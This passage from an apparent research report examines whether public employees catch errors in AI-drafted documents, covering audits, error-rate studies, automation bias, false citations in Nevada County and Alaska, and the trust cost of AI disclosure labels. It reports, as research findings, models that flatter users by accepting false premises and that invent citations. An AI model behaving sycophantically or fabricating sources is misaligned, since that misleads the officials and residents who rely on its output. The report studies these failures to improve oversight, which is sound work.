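Omissions were the most common problem, and a doctor could catch them only by remembering the conversation or replaying it. The products may also perform worse than the results indicate, because vendors produced the notes on their own premises without a live demonstration. They could have run a recording several times and submitted the best version, although they had to attest that they hadn't edited it.

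Accuracy made up only 4 percent of the total score, with no minimum, so a product could have scored zero for accuracy and still been approved. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores but rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight.

These counts don't show how many errors reach patients' files, because guidelines told doctors to review the notes. The software did not make doctors confirm that they had done so. The auditors recommended requiring confirmation, and Supply Ontario agreed to find out whether vendors could add it. Like the signatures on police reports, this confirmation would show that a doctor claimed to have read the note.

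The test does show how someone could measure the errors that staff miss. The evaluators knew what was on the recordings, so they could spot both invented and missing details. If an auditor gave 50 doctors the same flawed notes to correct, the remaining errors would directly measure how well the review works. Neither Fort Worth nor Ontario tried anything like this with its own employees.

### Riverside, Austin and other places

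Public audits of whether staff follow AI rules appear to be rare. The auditors of New York's agencies looked mainly at governance and a public chatbot, and most other related work has a similar focus.

Riverside County, in Southern California, is the closest American parallel to Fort Worth. The Riverside County Auditor-Controller's *Internal Audit Report 2026-005* (2026) covers the county's IT department, where the chief information officer or a designee must approve every generative AI system, its uses and its users. The auditors read the policy, interviewed staff, and reviewed training materials and documents on data protection. They concluded that the controls worked as designed and reported no findings. The steps they list don't include examining anything an employee had written with AI.

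In the same audit, the auditors used a stricter test to check whether the department kept track of equipment such as laptops and phones. They drew a random sample of 48 items and tried to find them. They found problems with 25, or 52 percent, and could not locate 18 at all. Managers replied that parts of an inventory process already existed but that staff did not apply it consistently. The auditors might have missed most of this if they had only read the equipment policy and interviewed the people responsible. The AI controls may be in better shape than the equipment tracking, but the auditors tested them much less strictly.

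In April 2025 the Austin, Texas, City Council's *Resolution No. 20250424-055* (2025) directed the city manager to audit how the city deploys and uses AI every year. Each audit must include a public report on what the systems do, where their data comes from, how they improve services, and any risks of bias or misuse. The council also asked for a policy requiring human review with every use of AI.

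No such audit appears to be public yet. In December 2025, Kerrica Laake, the city's chief information officer, wrote in *Staff Response to Artificial Intelligence Resolution 20250424-055* that her department would update its AI policy, create a registry of AI systems and post any audit findings that weren't confidential. She gave no date for the first audit and didn't say who would carry it out.

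Through March 2026, the city auditor's list, the City of Austin's *Audit reports*, included a 2025 audit of the police department's license plate readers but nothing on AI use in general. The AI audit could still have been done, since the council assigned it to the city manager rather than the auditor. Even an audit completed on time might not show how staff use AI. The resolution requires the public report to cover systems and risks, but not how often employees checked a draft or what they missed.

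Other governments have taken smaller steps. Denver's auditor, Timothy O'Brien, included the city's use of AI in his 2025 audit plan (City and County of Denver, *Auditor prioritizes AI and the city's budget in his 2025 Audit Plan*, 2024), but the outcome is unclear. Seattle's council asked for a series of reports on the city's AI investments and use of AI, and the city assigned them to its own IT department. Those reports may be informative, but they are not independent audits because the department is describing its own programs.

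Auditors in New South Wales, Australia, also examined ten agencies with significant AI use. All ten kept an AI register, but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*.

### What each kind of evidence can miss

Chat logs show some of what surveys and network records miss. Reporters could read both the questions employees asked and the answers they received in the logs from Everett and Bellingham. A more recent case from Georgia shows how much chat logs can add to an interview.

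The AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) summarizes an investigation by Steven Hsieh for the news site Transformer. Hsieh obtained 1,974 ChatGPT sessions, covering almost three years, from the account of Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell. Spell could get a complete ordinance, resolution or policy with one prompt. He finished some sessions in about three minutes, and the text then went onto the council's agenda. The council passed an anti-discrimination policy four days after ChatGPT wrote it, with only the contact details changed. Nobody told council members before they voted that AI had drafted the documents.

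Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. An auditor who relied on interviews might have recorded the first part of that answer as evidence of a working control. The log doesn't disprove Spell's answer, since four days is plenty of time to read a policy and a good draft may need no changes. But an auditor can use the log to identify exactly which documents to compare with the law.

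| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys and interviews | The tools and habits that staff report | Use that staff hide or managers don't know about |
| Demonstrations | Whether an employee knows how to check | Whether she checks when nobody is watching |
| Network records | Which sites staff visit and how much they send | The content they send, and any checking |
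| Chat logs | The prompts and the AI's answers | Checks outside the chat, and deleted chats |
| Finished documents compared with their sources | Errors that got past the employee | Whether AI or a person caused them |

Neither Fort Worth's auditors nor Ontario's drew a sample of finished documents and measured the errors in them. This would be slow, since the auditor would need the regulation behind each summary or the comments behind each report. But it would avoid the difficulty Fort Worth's auditors described, because the auditor wouldn't need to know in advance which documents involved AI. She could take 100 memos and letters at random, check them against their sources, and only then ask the employees how they wrote them. If enough of the documents involved AI, she could compare their error rate with that of the others to see whether staff had been making just as many mistakes on their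 own.

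## Whether staff can catch the errors

Auditors have not measured how many AI errors public employees miss. The best substitute is to combine evidence on how often current models are wrong with evidence on how often people notice. Most of the experiments on noticing errors involve doctors, so their results apply only roughly to a clerk checking a letter.

### How often current models are wrong

The best models now answer nearly all easy questions correctly on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent right.

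But a government office needs the right answer every time, and the models did worse by that measure. Kelly and colleagues arranged the questions in sets of four close variants and asked each question six times. They calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each variant in a set four times. The top five models averaged 85.8 percent.

Models that were close on single answers differed much more in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on single answers and by 29.4 points on whole sets. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, got 68.7 percent of single answers right but only 18.6 percent of the sets. An employee who uses a free chatbot may be relying on a similarly small model without knowing it.

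These figures aren't error rates for office work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. More than half of the questions involve pictures, and the models couldn't search the web. On the sets without pictures, the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 percent.

Specialist questions are closer to what a benefits worker or planner might ask. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, on skin disease. It answered 92.7 percent of 2,207 multiple-choice questions correctly. On 437 open-ended questions about cases that doctors published after its training ended, it got 77.1 percent right, or 80.5 percent when it could consult medical texts. A question about last month's change to a zoning code is more like the second set, because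 the model can't have learned the answer in training. OpenAI's current models would probably do better on both sets.

Government Technology's *California Prosecutor Says AI Caused Errors in Criminal Case* reports that a 2025 court petition suggested much higher error rates, with AI inventing material in 17 to 82 percent of legal uses. The range is so wide that it probably mixes different tools and tasks, and it is too old to describe the models of late 2026. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for the work that public employees most often give to chatbots, such as drafting letters and summarizing comments.

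### What a check of every claim would reveal

If an employee follows her city's verification rule and looks up every claim in a draft, she will catch invented laws and studies. But she may miss a real source that doesn't support the claim, since the title looks right and the link works. Physicians who examined the citations of an AI system built by Chanda and colleagues judged that only 60.6 percent of the cited sources supported its answers. New York City's 2025 guidance covers real sources that don't support the claim.

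An employee also has to look up the claims that seem fine, because a permit fee of $85 that should be $86 looks as trustworthy as a correct one. In 40 percent of the cases where a model failed a question in *Humanity's First Exam*, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on only 7 percent of the questions they got wrong, Google's on 14 percent and Anthropic's on 39 percent.

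Looking up the claims in an AI tool's output doesn't reveal what the tool left out. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that research on automation distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they overlook a problem that the tool didn't flag. To find an omission, the employee would have to read the original, as one in Everett did with the 29 public comments, or already know the subject, as San Francisco expects.

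An employee is unlikely to notice a chatbot's sycophancy if she relies on the chatbot for confirmation. In about 8 percent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analyzed, the model accepted a false premise or solved a familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given. An employee who asks why state law requires 30 days' notice might therefore get a plausible reason even if the law requires 10. People accept false premises too. When the researchers asked four volunteers about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

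*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found in an experiment that police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their own intuitive judgement. A sycophantic model will agree with users whether or not they are right.

Detecting bias can require comparing hundreds of files. Suppose a tool recommends interviews for 30 percent of the applicants from one group and 20 percent of equally qualified applicants from another. By a standard statistical calculation, a reviewer would need about 290 files from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. A manager who fills six posts a year will never see that many, but a personnel department might.

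Someone who asks a chatbot a question only once can't tell whether its answers are inconsistent. Asking again in a new chat would expose some inconsistencies, as it did when New York's auditors tested the MyCity chatbot, but it would miss errors that the model repeats every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, roughly half of the models' shortfall on whole sets came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

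A successful trial run is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the same test, failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants, and most sets with any failure had only one. A clerk who tests a chatbot on the fee for a fence permit and gets the right answer still can't assume it will be right about the fee for a shed. Two employees using the same product may also face quite different risks if their settings differ. When the researchers reduced the time Gemini 4 Carbon spent reasoning, its score on sets of arithmetic and rule-following questions fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent.

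### Experiments with doctors and officials

Chanda and colleagues studied 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, who each answered 16 questions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. The system made the errors itself; the researchers did not plant any.

Overall, the AI raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, and only one physician did worse with it than without it. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's advice and abandoned 23 right ones.

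In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Those 23 cases are more worrying for a verification rule, because the physicians had known the right answer.

That is a huge difference, but 23 cases are very few. The researchers also didn't assign the supportive-looking sources at random, so the questions that came with them may have been harder ones, where a wrong answer was easier to believe. Physicians had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, while an office worker often starts from the AI's draft and has no answer of her own to defend.

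In a randomized experiment summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues deliberately gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations on written medical cases. The recommendations made the clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not eliminate the effect. Explanations also didn't change the police officers' trust in AI advice. A city that buys a tool because it "explains its reasoning" shouldn't count on those explanations to help staff catch more errors.

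*AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors got the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but they did not reliably beat the AI alone. In an earlier trial, doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. If the same is true in government, adding a reviewer to a good model may take more time without improving accuracy much, at least when the reviewer has no information that the model lacks. A caseworker who has met the family often has such information.

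Selten and colleagues concluded from the police experiment that officers don't simply defer to AI, so their discretion may correct some faulty recommendations. But an officer who accepts only the advice that fits his own view will keep his own biases. In experiments on predictions of teachers' performance, people also did not defer to an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it. However, they were more willing to accept a forecast of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the forecast came from an algorithm or a human expert.

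Working conditions probably have a large effect on whether staff catch errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, and that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts it. Better models may make this bias worse. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical AI, warns that high accuracy can increase the risk that people accept the remaining errors without noticing them.

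### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula combines the two kinds of evidence. Let *n* be the number of factual claims in a draft, *e* the chance that any one of them is wrong, and *d* the chance that the employee catches a wrong one. The chance that a given claim is wrong in the final letter is *e*(1 − *d*). If errors are independent, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *d*))<sup>*n*</sup>.

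The rates below are illustrative, not measurements of any government's work. Each row assumes a letter with 20 claims.

| Situation | Claims that are wrong | Errors caught | Letters with a surviving error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 2% | 0% | 33% |
| Hurried check | 2% | 50% | 18% |
| Careful check | 2% | 90% | 4% |
| Better model, careless check | 0.2% | 10% | 4% |

An office that sends 100 such letters a month would send about 18 with an error if staff checked them hurriedly and about four if they checked carefully. The last row shows that a model with a tenth as many errors can make up for a very inattentive reader. An office could therefore upgrade its model, let its checking become very lax, and see no improvement in its letters.

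A busy employee would probably catch fewer than 90 percent of the errors. The human volunteers in *Humanity's First Exam* got 90.8 percent of the final original questions right, but only after the researchers had dropped any question that more than one of four volunteers missed. In the dermatology study, physicians who started with the right answer kept it 65 percent of the time when the AI gave a wrong one. Neither figure measures fact-checking directly, and an employee who looks up every citation could do better than both on invented sources. But if employees caught only 65 percent of errors, about 13 percent of the letters would still contain one.

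Errors in real drafts aren't independent. If a model misreads one table, it may get six figures wrong in the same letter, so the errors are concentrated in fewer letters. The employee's attention also varies, and most of the errors she misses may be in the letters she skims on a Friday afternoon.

The formula also does not count omissions. Suppose each letter should contain five essential points, the model omits each one 2 percent of the time, and the employee never notices because she checks only what is on the page. The share of faulty letters then rises from 4 to about 13 percent, even with careful fact-checking.

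### Alaska's cellphone resolution

In 2024 Alaska's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, put a draft resolution on cellphones in schools into a generative AI tool to find more sources. Her department posted the resolution on its website before a state board meeting. Four of its six citations were to studies that don't exist, according to the Juneau Empire's *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* (2024). The journals were real, and one link led to a different article, "Sexualized Behaviors on Facebook".

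No state AI rule seems to have applied, since the article points to a lack of state policy on AI tools. The resolution didn't disclose that the department had used one. Bishop said she noticed the mistake before the meeting and sent board members correct citations, but the false ones stayed on the website until a reporter asked the department for the studies. A spokesperson first called the false citations "placeholders."

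The corrected version, which Bishop said the board voted on, still contained errors. It still referred to a fictitious 2019 study to support the claim that students in schools with cellphone restrictions had less stress and higher achievement. The new citation led to a real study, but of mental health rather than achievement. The department missed these errors even though it knew what kind of mistake to look for. Someone apparently checked that the new source existed without checking that it supported the claim.

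### False citations in Nevada County

Prosecutors in Nevada County, California, had a stronger duty to verify than most public employees. Lawyers must make sure that the cases they cite to a court are real, and courts can fine those who don't. The district attorney's office still filed briefs with false citations in four criminal cases in 2025.

*Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order* (Santina, White and colleagues, 2026), filed by lawyers for Kyle Kjoller, one of the defendants, has the fullest list of errors. The first known brief, from 8 August, contained invented quotations from four cases. A second, five days later, cited 12 cases and constitutional provisions and got only one entirely right. On 28 August a judge raised the problems in the first brief with the office's second-in-command. By her account, the office immediately warned its lawyers not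 to rely on AI in their legal work and told them to check their past filings.

A week later the office filed a brief against Kjoller's petition for release before trial. It cited three cases that don't exist, and one citation led to a case about whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon. Santina and colleagues count at least four faulty briefs after the judge's warning and six altogether. They write that the trial court or defense lawyers, not prosecutors, found all of them.

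This is one side's account, and the office disputes part of it. Government Technology's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors* reports that the office says two prosecutors filed the faulty briefs within about four weeks. The office's audit of 18 months of filings found only minor citation problems, which it said did not appear to come from AI. But the office has changed its account before. In November 2025, District Attorney Jesse Wilson blamed AI for the errors in only one case and human error for those in two others, according to Government Technology. Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* recounts that by February 2026 the office had admitted that Kjoller's brief had "all the markings" of AI errors.

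Wilson told the appeals court that "deceptively plausible fabrications" are difficult to detect without careful scrutiny. That may be true of a misdescribed ruling, but it is a poor excuse for missing a nonexistent case, because a lawyer can check whether a case exists by typing the citation into a legal database.

The prosecutor who filed most of the briefs gave a different explanation. *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) reports her sworn statement that a supervisor urged staff to use AI but that the office had no policy or training on using it responsibly. She had used it to edit her documents and didn't know it could insert cases that don't exist, according to CalMatters. She also said she couldn't be certain which errors came from AI and which were her own. If she is right about the editing, a rule that treats editing as the safe use of AI may mislead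 staff, because someone who asks only for better wording has less reason to check for new facts.

The Nevada County District Attorney's Office said in a statement that it later adopted an AI policy that every employee acknowledged, trained its lawyers and appointed an AI coordinator. In August 2026 the appeals court decided to appoint a judge to investigate and consider sanctions. No findings appear to be public yet.

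A courtroom is one of the best places to catch an invented citation because, unlike a staff memo on parking fees, a court filing has a judge and an opposing lawyer with reason to look it up. But Kjoller's lawyers argued that neither the court nor the public defender could check every case that prosecutors cite. The Daily Journal reports that the public defender's budget is less than half the district attorney's.

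### Green's case against human oversight

Spatola (2026) points out in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review remains the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy, from the White House's national framework to new state bills. Green (2021) argues that this safeguard rests on an assumption that few policymakers have tested. He reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid decisions by a machine alone, some stress that officials may overrule the machine, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

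Green's first objection is that people can't reliably do what these policies ask. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is and to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones, and neither training nor explanations has dependably fixed this. Green's second objection is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a faulty algorithm look safe and lets agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the harm by blaming the person who signed off.

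He would put the burden on institutions instead. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One reply is that Green's argument concerns a harder task than checking a letter. Many of the algorithms he discusses produce a score or prediction, such as the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. An official can look up a citation, but she can't look up whether a prediction is right. The invented cases in Nevada County were easy to catch, and defense lawyers caught them. Everett employees also corrected ChatGPT's false laws and figures, which is further evidence that people can do this kind of checking.

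Green could answer that it makes little difference to the defendant whether prosecutors couldn't check or just didn't, and that a policy has to work with the staff and workloads an office has. According to the Ford School (2025), he made a similar point to the *Financial Times* when he described overseers with tight schedules and many cases to review. But the difference affects the remedy. If staff can check citations but don't, an office can give them time, spot-check their work and discipline those who skip the checks. Those measures wouldn't help an official who has no way to tell a good risk score from a bad one.

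Another reply is that people may perform better under more favorable conditions than those the experiments tested. Green accepts that nobody knows how well people could perform at best, and that they can do better when they decide before seeing the machine's answer. The 2026 diagnosis trial gives some reason for optimism, since doctors improved whether the AI's opinion came before or after their own.

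Green's remedy is also too much work for small governments. A township with four office staff can't run an experiment before its clerk uses Copilot to draft a notice about leaf collection. It could reasonably reserve the full procedure for tools that affect benefits, jobs or policing, and use test results from larger governments. Green's objection seems right for those tools and for most rules that rely on human judgement, but it is much weaker against a rule requiring staff to look up every law they cite.

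### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The evidence is best for source links, but it is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the AI's output easy to verify compared with doing the whole task alone, and can increase it otherwise. A link to the exact paragraph of a city code makes verification easy, unlike a link to a 300-page budget. In the dermatology study, the AI's answers were correct 92.9 percent of the time when physicians agreed that at least one source supported them, and 65.8 percent of the time when they found no support. Sources are therefore a useful signal, but the physicians who wrongly gave up their own answers had also read the sources and usually thought that one of them supported the AI.

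*Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. This suits decisions such as ranking bids, where an evaluator can write down her own scores first. Before asking Copilot for a summary, an analyst could list the points it must include, then check the draft against her list. That would catch some omissions, but only of points she had listed. The research on deciding first doesn't appear to have tested this approach with summaries.

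If two reviewers each independently catch half the errors, together they catch three-quarters, and adding the second reviewer cuts the share of faulty letters in the illustrative calculation from 18 to about 10 percent. The gain disappears if the second reviewer assumes that the first has already checked, or if both overlook the same plausible mistake. Everett's mayor credited several layers of review for the accuracy of the city's development plan, but nobody tested whether one reviewer would have done as well.

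Sampling measures how well the checking works, which the other safeguards don't, but it doesn't stop an error in a letter that nobody selects. A supervisor could also plant 20 realistic errors, such as a wrong deadline or a missing condition, in practice drafts and count how many her staff find. If they find ten, the estimated detection rate is 50 percent, although with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from 27 to 73 percent. Repeating the exercise each quarter would narrow the range. The results would also be close to the evidence Green wants agencies to produce.

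Warnings alone seem to be a weak safeguard. Nevada County's prosecutors filed more false citations after the office reminded them to verify. The office has since switched to an AI program from a legal research service, which may reduce invented cases. But Mary-Beth Moylan, who teaches legal ethics at the University of the Pacific, said such programs can still give inaccurate information and may miss when a judge is playing down part of a ruling, according to Government Technology.

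### When an agent acts without a draft

Every check described so far depends on an employee reading what the AI produces before anyone acts on it. An AI agent, however, carries out a series of steps itself. Eureka's program prepares invoices for payment but still leaves the last step to a person. If the city let the program send the money too, a verification rule would apply only after the payment had gone out.

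Errors can also spread from one step to the next. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that when companies build agents into their operations, a wrong judgement may carry into further planning and a chain of actions. If an agent misreads a vendor's name in its first step, it may update the wrong account, pay the wrong company and record both actions. An employee who later checks that record against the account would find that they match and could miss the error.

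High accuracy on each step isn't enough for a long task. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, it would complete the whole task without an error about 82 percent of the time. The real figure could be higher, because some agents notice and repair their own mistakes. The consistency results in *Humanity's First Exam* are still a reason for caution, although Kelly and colleagues tested single answers, not agents.

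The obvious remedy is to make the agent stop for approval before it does anything hard to reverse, such as paying a bill, denying an application or deleting a file. Eureka requires administrators to authorize agents, which is a cruder check but at least makes someone decide which tasks are safe to hand over. Approval works best when it is rare, because an employee who must approve 200 payments a day will soon click through them without checking, and automation bias will be as much of a problem as it is with drafts. A city could let the agent pay small recurring bills within a fixed limit and reserve approval for new vendors and unusual amounts.

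Some developers hope a second AI can check the work. It might catch slips that tired people miss, but like people, it may trust its sources too much. *Trusting the Tool* examines this problem in models that search software for security flaws using reports from another program. It tries remedies first developed for people, including making the model commit to an answer before it sees the report.

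## What a disclosure label achieves

When an employee misses an error, the reader is usually the next person who could catch it. A label might warn her that the text could be wrong. If the text is a letter about her own benefits or permit, the label might also help her appeal. Many officials hope that being open about AI will keep residents' trust. Auditors, however, need a record of which documents involved AI and how staff used it.

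No single label suits all four purposes. Some governments ask only for a general notice that AI was used. Others ask for the names of the tool and the person who reviewed the text, and Washington State, in its 2023 guidelines, also asks for the full prompt.

| Purpose | General notice | Tool and reviewer | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of errors | Weak, because it doesn't point to any claim | Slightly better, for readers who know the tool's faults | Better, because readers can see how much the AI had to supply |
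| Appeal | Poor without a contact | Good with a contact | Useful once a dispute begins |
| Trust | Usually a small cost | A cost, possibly a larger one | Unknown |
| Record for auditors | Enough to find the documents | Enough to find the reviewer | Best |

A resident who wants to challenge a letter needs a contact more than she needs the prompt, so San Francisco's notice, which lists one, works well for her. An auditor would rather have the prompt. An office can serve both by printing a short notice on the letter and filing the prompt with its own copy. California has a similar rule for police, who must disclose AI use in the report and keep the first draft separately.

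### What disclosure costs in trust

The best-known evidence on trust comes from Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025), which reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In all of them, people had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who did not. Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025) gives some of the numbers. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned that he had graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18 percent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less.

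Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the person had used AI only for proofreading, or when the disclosure added that a human had reviewed the output. San Francisco's template includes a statement to residents that city staff checked the text, which may not prevent this loss of trust. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it didn't disappear.

Whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory also made no difference. A city therefore can't expect residents to overlook a label just because its policy requires one. Residents might react less if every letter they received had a label, but testing that would require a different experiment.

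*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a later paper by Schilke and Reimann (2026), traces the penalty to suspicions that using AI is not the normal way to do the job, that the person isn't committed to the job, and that the work doesn't express her own judgement. The second suspicion is close to what bothered Bre Garcia about Everett's reply to her snow complaint.

### Experiments with public messages

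Residents may expect something different from a health agency than from a professor or designer. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues tested this with 1,500 American adults in December 2024. Each participant saw four real social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on subjects such as strep throat and hearing loss. Some posts had a badge and a caption stating that AI had generated or edited the message. Others had no label or a statement that AI was not involved. As far as the researchers knew, people had written all of the posts, so any difference in responses came from the label, not the quality of the text.

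The AI labels lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Posts labeled "edited by AI" were rated no more credible than those labeled "generated by AI". People who saw a label also learned less from the posts. Long and colleagues put the loss at 17 percent of the content, but their statistics seem to show 17 percent lower odds of answering a question correctly, a much smaller effect. Participants averaged about 79 percent correct, and 17 percent lower odds would reduce that to about 76 percent. Even so, a health agency has reason to worry about a label that makes people remember less of its accurate advice.

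A final group saw unlabeled posts and then read that news reports had exposed the CDC's hidden use of AI. They trusted the agency half a point less than did people who had seen a label from the start. Residents of Everett and Bellingham similarly learned about the chatbot from reporters. Schilke and Reimann also found that exposure by someone else reduces trust more than disclosure does.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a better sample, 3,861 British adults whom a survey firm had recruited from randomly chosen addresses. Everyone read a news article about a universal basic income, and half saw a sentence at the end stating that ChatGPT had generated it. Those readers rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were less interested in the policy, but they supported it just as much as the other half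 did.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found no significant change even in perceived accuracy. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy and attributed it to an expert AI, to a human expert or to nobody. About 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it. The argument moved opinions by almost ten points out of 100, with or without the label. The word "expert" may have weakened the label's effect, and the smaller sample could have been insufficient to detect a drop as slight as the British one.

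The penalty for a government message is therefore probably real but small, and it comes more from the label than from AI's prose. *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025) found that people rated messages between citizens and officials as clearer and more polite after AI had modified them.

A fuller explanation might reduce the penalty, but the evidence is mixed. Long and colleagues cite an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which the penalty disappeared when readers learned that AI had played only a limited part. However, Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports that learning about the AI use affected readers more than any reassurance that humans had checked the work. Even if an explanation helps, a footer has little room for one.

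### Whether labels help readers notice errors

The labels in these experiments mostly made readers a little more suspicious of everything, whereas a useful warning would make them more suspicious of false statements than of true ones. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments with more than 4,000 people in which the words "AI-generated" reduced trust in a news story by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false.

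Labels may still prompt people to check sources. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people news articles with no label, a one-line label or a detailed one. The detailed label described what the AI had done, stated that editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Readers could spend a token to see an article's source, and they believed tokens were limited. They checked sources most often with the detailed label and least often with no label. Only the detailed label lowered their trust, yet about two-thirds preferred it.

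This is encouraging, but 40 people is a small sample, and "checking" meant revealing the source's logo and headline. The result doesn't show that anyone would have found a mistake. None of these experiments tested how many readers would notice a wrong deadline in a government letter.

Readers of government letters often couldn't find an error even if they looked for one. A woman who applies for rental assistance knows her income, so she can spot a wrong figure. She is much less likely to know that the letter misstates the income limit. A notice asking her to check her name, income and dates would probably help her catch more errors than one naming the AI model, and it would be just as useful on a letter written without AI.

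### Why an employee might leave the label off

People rarely suspect that an unlabeled text was written by AI. In an experiment described by the University of Michigan, Zhu and Molnar (2026) showed more than 1,300 Americans AI-written messages, such as an emailed apology. Participants who were told nothing about the author tended to assume that a person had written the message. Heavy users of AI were no more skeptical than people who never used it.

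The employee therefore faces a fairly certain small loss if she labels her letter and an unlikely larger one if she doesn't. If, for illustration, an office would lose three times as much trust from exposure as from a label, leaving the label off would preserve more trust on average whenever the chance of discovery is below one in three. For a routine email, the chance is surely much lower than that. The employee may have even less reason to label than her office does, because the label can embarrass her today, while a news story two years later would mostly hurt her agency.

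*The AI Transparency Trap*, published by Van Buren County, Michigan, warns that a single line about AI at the foot of a recycling bulletin might undo the trust the bulletin was meant to build. The county's policy, adopted in March 2025, requires staff to label AI output clearly in public-facing contexts. The article ends by asking whether AI helped to write it and jokingly answers "uhm, maybe", which is a poor substitute for the label if AI did help.

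Professional pride also discourages labeling. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 19 people in fields such as law, IT and human resources, and found that workers could see removing the signs of AI from a text as proof of their expertise. San José's citation rule rewards the same skill because it includes a test of tone. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one respondent said, "I would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools".

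A penalty for hiding AI use would deter staff only if they expected to be caught. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) points out that some writers will ignore a penalty if they think nobody can detect the AI. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that AI detectors could help enforce a mandatory disclosure rule. But detectors are unreliable, as San José warns its staff, and a city that relied on them could discipline someone who had written every word herself. Logs from the city's own tools, like the one Axon's software keeps, would be fairer evidence.

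### How many employees conceal their use

In Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 57 percent of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own. The survey covered all kinds of employers. Only 40 percent of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and many of the others may have broken no rule by not disclosing their use.

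Public First's Google-sponsored *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries. In workplaces that provided few AI tools or little support, 70 percent of enthusiastic users worked with AI without their manager's knowledge, and 64 percent used personal logins. These figures cover only the keenest users in the worst-equipped offices, so the shares among all public servants are probably much lower. Still, they suggest that some secrecy comes from a lack of approved tools, which a city can fix more easily than embarrassment about using AI.

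Thomson Reuters found in 2026 that about 27 percent of government professionals admitted using AI tools their organization had not approved, compared with 34 percent of professionals across industries. These figures don't quite measure concealment, since a manager may know about an unapproved tool and say nothing.

All three surveys depend on people admitting to something they may want to hide, so the true figures could be higher. The unlabeled letters from Everett and Bellingham don't depend on such admissions, but they don't show why staff left the labels off. Some of Everett's staff may not have known about the city's labeling rule.

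### Labels on edited text

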